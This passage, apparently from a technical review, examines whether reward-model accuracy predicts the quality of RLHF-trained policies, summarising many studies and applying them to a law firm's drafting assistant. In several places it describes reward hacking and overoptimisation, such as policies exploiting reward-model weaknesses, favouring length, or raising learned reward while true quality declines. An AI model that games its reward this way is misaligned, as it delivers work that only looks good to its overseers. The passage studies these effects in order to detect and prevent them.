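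These conditions make it easier for accuracy to predict policy quality, because the policy and all ten reward models started from the same language model, and the reward models differed only in random label errors. Reward models in actual use also differ systematically, for example in how much they favour long answers. When Wen and colleagues used publicly available reward models for best-of-32 selection, the more accurate ones again tended to select better answers, but models with similar accuracy could give noticeably different results.

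In a separate experiment, a moderate KL penalty (coefficient 0.05) raised the overall rank correlation between held-out accuracy and policy quality from 0.48 to 0.67. But the score for the most accurate model's policy fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the penalty made it harder to pick the single best reward model by accuracy. Without a penalty, the same reward models gave a correlation of 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in this one, so differences of about 0.1 between these correlations mean little.

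### When the reward models differ only in the amount of data

A firm deciding whether to buy more comparisons wants to know specifically whether a rise in accuracy from the extra data will lead to better drafts. Wen and colleagues split their training data into ten parts and trained one reward model on the first part, another on the first two, and so on. They also trained reward models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all on the same data. With best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well across the models trained on different amounts of data than across the models of different sizes.

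They suggest that the models in the first series were too similar in accuracy. That is plausible, since learning curves are shallow. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured for summaries, ten times the data adds less than 4 points of accuracy. A rise of one or two points after a new batch of comparisons, or no rise at all, is therefore weak evidence about whether the policy will improve.

### Which test pairs predict the outcome

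The firm can make its accuracy figure more useful by choosing test pairs that resemble the answers the reward model will later score. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the range. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the test pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one, and reinforcement learning results most closely when they combined a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning pushing the policy further, so that the reward model has to score better answers than it would in best-of-N selection.

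A firm that plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include some drafts that are better than its assistant can currently write, such as drafts that a partner has corrected.

Held-out accuracy correlated with policy quality whether or not the test answers came from the policy itself. When Wen and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-8B, the model they were optimising, the rank correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for reinforcement learning. With the original RewardBench answers, which came from many models, it was 0.75 and 0.61.

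The prompts mattered more. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.61 when accuracy was measured on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 when it was measured on chat, code or safety pairs. This pattern mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning, where even accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.15 with results in mathematics. Training on one kind of prompt may have affected the policy's answers to the others.

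Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts. As that share grew, accuracy still predicted best-of-N results almost as well, but its correlation with reinforcement learning results fell steadily. A firm should therefore test its reward model on its own case files, in the form its assistant will receive them, and not only on a public legal benchmark.

Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Five answers make ten pairs instead of one, so the gain is small for the extra work if lawyers have to judge them all. When Wen and colleagues held the number of noisy judgements constant, extra answers per prompt still helped a little for best-of-N, though the benefit shrank quickly with each addition, but did not significantly help for reinforcement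 learning.

### Nine policies that people judged

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead of a gold model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading general-purpose reward models ranked them. For each reward model, the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer with one from a randomly chosen place in its ranking, then trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. The nine policies therefore differed only in which reward model supplied the preferences.

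Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in six days on the nine policies and three unmodified models. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate for the best against the worst. Only five of the nine policies scored higher than the starting model, which scored 1178.

Frick and colleagues compared these results with many tests of a reward model. The best predictor was ordinary pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between that accuracy and the policies' Arena scores is 0.71, but with only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation also falls to 0.28 without the two most accurate reward models, Athene-70B and Athene-8B, which four of the researchers had helped to develop.

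Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose answers people had voted on. How closely this ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, reproduced the human ranking almost perfectly but had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs of answers, at 56.6%. The policy trained with it scored slightly below the starting model.

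Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the trained policy's quality better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The firm could likewise report accuracy separately for pleadings, indictments and legal research, and pay most attention to the lowest figure.

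A reward model can also raise its accuracy on human votes by favoring long answers. A rule that always chose the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes, beating three of the nine reward models. On pairs where one answer was objectively correct, the same rule scored 46%. Accuracy on these pairs predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy on votes did. But when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation for these pairs stayed the same, while the correlation for votes fell slightly.

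### A good selector can be a poor trainer

Malik and colleagues compared the two uses of a reward model on a larger scale. For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

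The answers in this test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model chosen deliberately. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice among those answers revealed little about its quality. A firm with a strong drafting assistant may find accuracy less predictive for the same reason.

They then trained policies with 17 reward models, starting each policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table gives averages over the benchmarks in each test. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the benchmarks in the last column.

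| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

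In the first two rows, the RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of about 0.9 with the trained policy's performance, but nearly all of it comes from the three bad reward models. Among the nine decent ones, the correlation is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models, so an extra 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to reinforcement learning. For best-of-16, the same nine have a correlation of about 0.7, though the lowest-scoring one accounts for much of that.

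The levelling off may not be entirely due to the reward models. DPO training on the same comparisons produced a policy that scored 60.3, almost exactly where the nine levelled off, so the starting policy or the training data may have been the limit. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best result from any point in training and across several training settings. This hides any later decline from overoptimisation, which a better reward model might have delayed.

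The third row matters most to a firm that wants to download a reward model. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but training with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The mismatch between Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was not large, since both descend from the same base model. Repeating the training with a smaller KL penalty did not close the gap. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, those with higher scores tended to produce *worse* policies (a correlation of about −0.7). Four other accuracy tests showed a similar pattern.

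Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model. A general reward model that scores higher than the firm's own on legal comparisons could be better for picking drafts but worse for training the assistant.

### When the less accurate reward model wins

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the less accurate reward model produced the policy people preferred. The researchers had a large language model compare summaries of Reddit posts, once with a short instruction and once with detailed criteria and a request to reason first. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and a policy with each reward model. On held-out human comparisons, the reward model from the short instruction was right 77.9% of the time and the one from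 the detailed instruction 74.2%. People preferred the summaries from the detailed-instruction policy 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

The policy trained on more accurate labels was also the better one. Labels from the detailed instruction agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the short one. However, Lee and colleagues trained only one policy of each kind, so some of the difference between the policies could be chance variation between training runs.

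They also compared reward models that had learned from human labels with ones that had learned from a language model's labels:

| Task | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with AI labels | Human judgement of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Equally good |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | No significant difference |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of answers harmless with human labels, 88% with AI labels |

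The accuracy test gave the first group an advantage because the test's labels came from the same source as that group's training data. The choice of policies may have helped the second group, since Lee and colleagues used both a language model's judgement and their own to decide which version of each policy to keep.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. Independent, highly accurate reward models scored the policies, so the evidence depends on those scores being accurate for answers that training had changed. Making a reward model less accurate on purpose would be a mistake. The result better supports the conclusion that something besides accuracy matters, which is also the starting point of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

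More recent experiments support that weaker conclusion. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to supply the reward for training the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply with RRM-32B, across general questions, science, code and instruction-following. A firm that looked only at benchmark accuracy and the training reward would have missed the difference.

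Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) tried to improve the accuracy measure by giving more weight to the mistakes most likely to harm training. For example, a mistake about an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect. Across three families of language models, their measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

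### Tests in specialised fields

Robotics provides the clearest positive result for reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (2026) trained a model to predict rewards from videos of a simulated robot, using exact labels from the simulator. Models with smaller errors on held-out videos led to clearly better reinforcement learning. However, the test measured how far predicted rewards were from the true ones, rather than how often the model ranked two answers correctly. The simulator also left no room for disagreement about which attempts were better, whereas lawyers often disagree about which pleadings are better.

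The results are much weaker where the target is individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict personal preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation with later results of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two other personalised tests, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and a rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The low correlations could therefore mean that accuracy is a poor guide to personalisation or that the sample was too small.

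In law, Huang and colleagues' best-of-4 check gave a rank correlation of 0.98, but it provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Why the correlations differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from which reward models the researchers compared. If the relationship between accuracy and policy quality is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a narrower range of accuracies lowers the correlation from $r$ to

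$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

where $u$ is the new spread divided by the old one. Suppose a firm's candidates vary a quarter as much as Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models. The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-N then falls to 0.40, even though accuracy affects the outcome exactly as before. This is the firm's usual position, because it will already have rejected the obviously bad candidates.

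The same effect may help explain why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and people's ratings of the trained policies. They had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores varied little. Some developers may also have tuned their models to that benchmark. Neither explanation implies that a higher score makes a policy worse.

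How well held-out accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-N chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, so a test on similar answers measures nearly the same skill. Frick and colleagues' DPO training was similar, because every training answer came from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the test pairs. This would explain why the same nine reward models could differ in best-of-16 selection but give almost identical results in reinforcement learning.

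Matching the test to the intended use helps only if the reward model also suits the policy. Malik and colleagues' reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did well on every accuracy test they tried, and their weakness appeared only when they were used to train policies. Before committing to reinforcement learning, the firm could train a policy briefly with each of its two best reward models and have lawyers compare the resulting drafts. If the lawyers favoured one policy 59% of the time, as in Lee and colleagues' reversal, about 240 judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

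## Why can equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

Two reward models can each order 75% of pairs correctly and still make different mistakes. One may misjudge the best drafts and the other the worst, or one may score drafts much further apart than the other. These differences affect the policy, but accuracy doesn't reflect them. Accuracy alone can predict the policy only when the errors are random in a particular way.

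### When accuracy is enough

Wen and colleagues relate accuracy to overoptimisation using a model in which a draft's learned reward equals its true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise both normally distributed. They solve it numerically, but there is a simple formula in terms of $\rho$, the correlation between learned and true reward.

Take two random drafts and let $u$ be the gap between their true rewards, divided by its standard deviation. On the same kind of scale, the gap between their learned rewards is $\rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$, where $v$ is an independent normal variable that comes from the noise. The point $(u, v)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model misorders the drafts when the two gaps have opposite signs, which happens for a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of directions. Its accuracy against the true order is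 therefore

$$a = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Gao and colleagues derive that if selection raises the average learned reward by 1 point, the true reward rises by $\rho^2$ points, and the rest of the increase is noise. Here $\rho^2$ equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the learned one. With best-of-N, the gain in true reward is $\rho$ times what a perfect reward model would achieve with the same N.

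| Accuracy | Share of the learned gain that is real ($\rho^2$) | True gain relative to a perfect reward model ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A firm has to correct for wrong test labels before using the table. With the 11% error rate estimated for the Chinese legal data, a measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of about 76%, which raises the real share of the learned gain from a third to about half. More comparisons of the same kind help if the noise comes from having too little data.

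Under these assumptions, stronger optimisation never lowers the true reward. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that the correlation between learned and true reward among the selected drafts falls towards zero as selection gets stricter. At 75% accuracy, the correlation is 0.71 among all drafts but only 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. Those top drafts are still 1.9 standard deviations better than average, so a weak correlation among them does not by itself indicate overoptimisation.

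Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under strong optimisation, which independent normal noise cannot explain. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the gold score hardly fell as selection got stronger with one gold reward model, but with another it fell for nearly all the imperfect copies, even though their accuracy was similar.

### Mistakes about the best drafts

A reward model could score every draft in the better half above every draft in the worse half, but rank the drafts within the better half in reverse. It would be wrong only on pairs that fall entirely within the better half, which are a quarter of random pairs, so its accuracy would be 75%. A reward model that reversed only the worse half would be equally accurate. The table shows the average quality of the draft each one selects, as a percentile of all the policy's drafts. Random selection would average 50.

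| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80 | 94 | 99 |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 78 | 94 | 99 |
| Independent normal noise | 75% | 71 | 83 | 92 |
| Better half reversed | 75% | 66 | 56 | 51 |

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy weights answers exponentially by score, so if the learned scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, a mistake at the top of the scale counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

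They then tested which pairs of answers are most useful for improving a rubric. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by working out what distinguished two answers. Good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and great ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with several other strong models added for variety. The researchers trained a policy on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model:

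| Pairs used to refine each rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which may exaggerate the gains. But great pairs also outperformed good ones on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. No experts labelled the pairs, so the experiment shows which comparisons are informative but not how many a firm's lawyers would need to label.

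Wrong answers can also reach the top because their scores vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies problems with right and wrong answers, whose scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N first helps and then hurts. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one when N roughly satisfies

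$$\ln N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Suppose three reward models each score a random right answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time. In the first model, the scores of right and wrong answers have the same standard deviation, and the wrong answers never catch up. In the second, the wrong answers' scores have a 25% larger standard deviation than the right answers' scores, and the wrong answers catch up at an N of about 28,000. In the third, the standard deviation is 50% larger, and they catch up at an N of about 26.

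The danger is greatest when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the starting policy, even under a KL penalty. They found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they measured, so this extreme case may be rare in practice.

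To check whether the reward model ranks the best drafts correctly, a firm can have it score 16 drafts of each document and ask lawyers to compare the two or three with the highest scores. If the lawyers find serious ranking mistakes, the firm should collect more pairs of strong drafts for training, because more random pairs would mostly teach the model to recognise mediocre work.

### Errors that follow a pattern

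A policy can learn to write longer drafts, but it can't learn to produce random noise. Gao and colleagues point out that rewarding length may be right for every training answer and still fail for longer drafts. In related experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

A judge that writes out its reasoning makes some of these patterns visible. *R-Align* compared the reasons given by the two similarly accurate generative judges that had produced such different policies. The table shows how often a judge picked the right answer for a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, for example because it had bullet points when the real difference was empathy:

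| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B (policy improved) | RRM-32B (policy deteriorated) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also graded whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the exact rates depend on one model's grading. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice.

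More labels of the same kind may not fix this problem. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose the right answer raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also required a matching explanation cut that rate to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. Answer-only training had a less consistent effect on a smaller model.

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons, but a firm can plot scores against length for drafts of the same document. The firm can also build test pairs in which the longer or better-formatted draft is worse. If the model's accuracy drops sharply on those pairs, the training data needs similar pairs.

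### Answers missing from the test

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a rare answer that a reward model overrates:

| Answer | Probability under the starting policy | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers, but it can be safe or harmful depending on the method used to optimize against it. Best-of-4 raises the average true quality from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47 because it picks answer 3 in 87% of cases. The optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ would produce answer 3 only about 5% of the time, because the learned reward for answer 3 is just 0.02 higher than for answer 1.

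Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit of this kind. They measure a reward model's error by squaring the difference between learned and true reward and averaging it over the starting policy's answers to one prompt. Call this average $\varepsilon^2$. They measure how far a better policy $\pi$ is from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by

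$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For example, $C$ is 100 for a policy that produces only the best 1% of the starting policy's answers, in their original proportions. For any method of choosing answers and any $C$ of at least 16 that is possible for the prompt, there is a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

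Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. With $C = 100$, the shortfall can be at least 0.125. The typical error can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong on a few drafts. For example, an error of 0.5 on 1% of drafts and none on the rest also gives a typical error of 0.05. This is a worst case, so most reward models with this error may do much better. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, likewise argue that low training error does not guarantee a good policy.

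A high enough correlation does provide some protection if the policy stays close to its starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{learned gain}}{\sigma_{\text{learned}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}\right),$$

where $\rho$ and both standard deviations refer to the starting policy's answers, and $C$ to the new policy. Suppose the learned scores are normally distributed and the new policy keeps only the top-scoring 10% of answers. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed true gain is about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with the 1.6 that independent normal noise would give. With a correlation of 0.7, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

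Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. Without a penalty, the larger model's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and to 16.9 with a penalty based on $C$. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs, but both clearly prevented the drop.

The firm should therefore test on drafts from the optimised policy as well as the starting one. Adding comparisons from the starting policy is inefficient, because an answer that appears 2% of the time is missing from 96% of random pairs. Fresh comparisons from the current policy are more useful. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of covering the same distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each. The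 predicted increase in the gold reward is $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ is their overoptimisation coefficient. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the formula's coefficients stay the same in every round.

### Correct scores that are too close together

Even a reward model that orders every pair correctly can train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues explain this by low *reward variance*, which means that the learned reward varies little across the policy's own answers to a prompt. The variance equals half the average squared score gap between two random answers. If four equally likely drafts score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 1.25. If they score 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53, the order is the same but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

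Reinforcement learning makes a draft more likely when its score is above the policy's current average. If every likely draft scores close to the average, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

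They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from an existing dataset. They also made an artificial reward model by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of these six reward models and the gold standard, after the researchers put all their rewards on a common scale:

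| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores moved closer together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than the gold standard did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation comes largely from the artificial model and doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy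 predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model mainly rewards citing the right statute and another mainly rewards answering the disputed evidence. A policy that always cites the right statute but often ignores the evidence will learn little from the first and much more from the second. A policy with the opposite habits will learn more from the first. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the starting policy. This could help explain why Malik and colleagues' most accurate reward models, which started from a different language model than the policy did, trained it poorly.

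High variance isn't sufficient either. One of the four public reward models had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't make up for low variance, because it also amplifies the random noise in each update. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. Low variance is a problem for training but not for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

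Some ranking mistakes can speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among one excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and others worth −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards first shifted the policy toward that answer and then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 let the policy move directly to the excellent one. Rubrics that give partial credit can cause the same problem. When a policy had to satisfy two constraints and earned half a point for each, it sometimes learned only the easier one.

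This is why one of Shang and colleagues' adjusted accuracy measures does not count ranking mistakes when every worse answer scores below the policy's average. But across 13 reward models and four policies, every version of the measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the trained policy's quality, and the correlation was sometimes negative.

The firm can measure reward variance without any labels by scoring several drafts for each case file. If the scores barely differ, it can ask lawyers whether the drafts differ in quality. If the lawyers find the drafts equally good, the reward model has nothing to distinguish, and the firm needs a more varied policy or harder cases. If they see clear differences, the firm should collect comparisons between those drafts. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, using pairs from the policy instead of the existing dataset doubled reward variance.

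### A small trial with experts

A best-of-N trial can reveal several of these problems before the firm pays for full training. For each case file, the policy writes 68 drafts. The reward model picks the best of four and, separately, the best of the other 64. Lawyers then compare the two picks without knowing which is which.

For a reward model with 75% accuracy and independent normal noise, the pick from 64 should be better about 79% of the time. For one that ranks the better half of drafts in reverse order, the pick should be better only about 12% of the time. If lawyers err at the 11% rate estimated earlier, they would prefer the pick from 64 in about 73% of cases with the first model and 20% with the second. About 35 judgements would usually be enough to distinguish 73% from an even split. Smaller problems would take more judgements to detect, but if lawyers don't prefer the pick from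 64, the firm has no reason to optimise that hard.

Calibration on a fixed test set, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, is a poor substitute for such a trial. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, its rank correlation with the result was only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

The trial uses only drafts that the starting policy can write, so reinforcement learning also needs checks during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers used an answer key to check all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run. Their reward's average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed steady as the answers changed. But the better reward only partly translated into a better policy, because some groups of answers gave almost no usable signal.

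Lawyers can't check every draft, but they can compare a few dozen drafts from the current policy with drafts from earlier in training. If the learned reward is still rising but the lawyers no longer prefer the newer drafts, the firm should stop training and use the newer drafts for its next comparisons.
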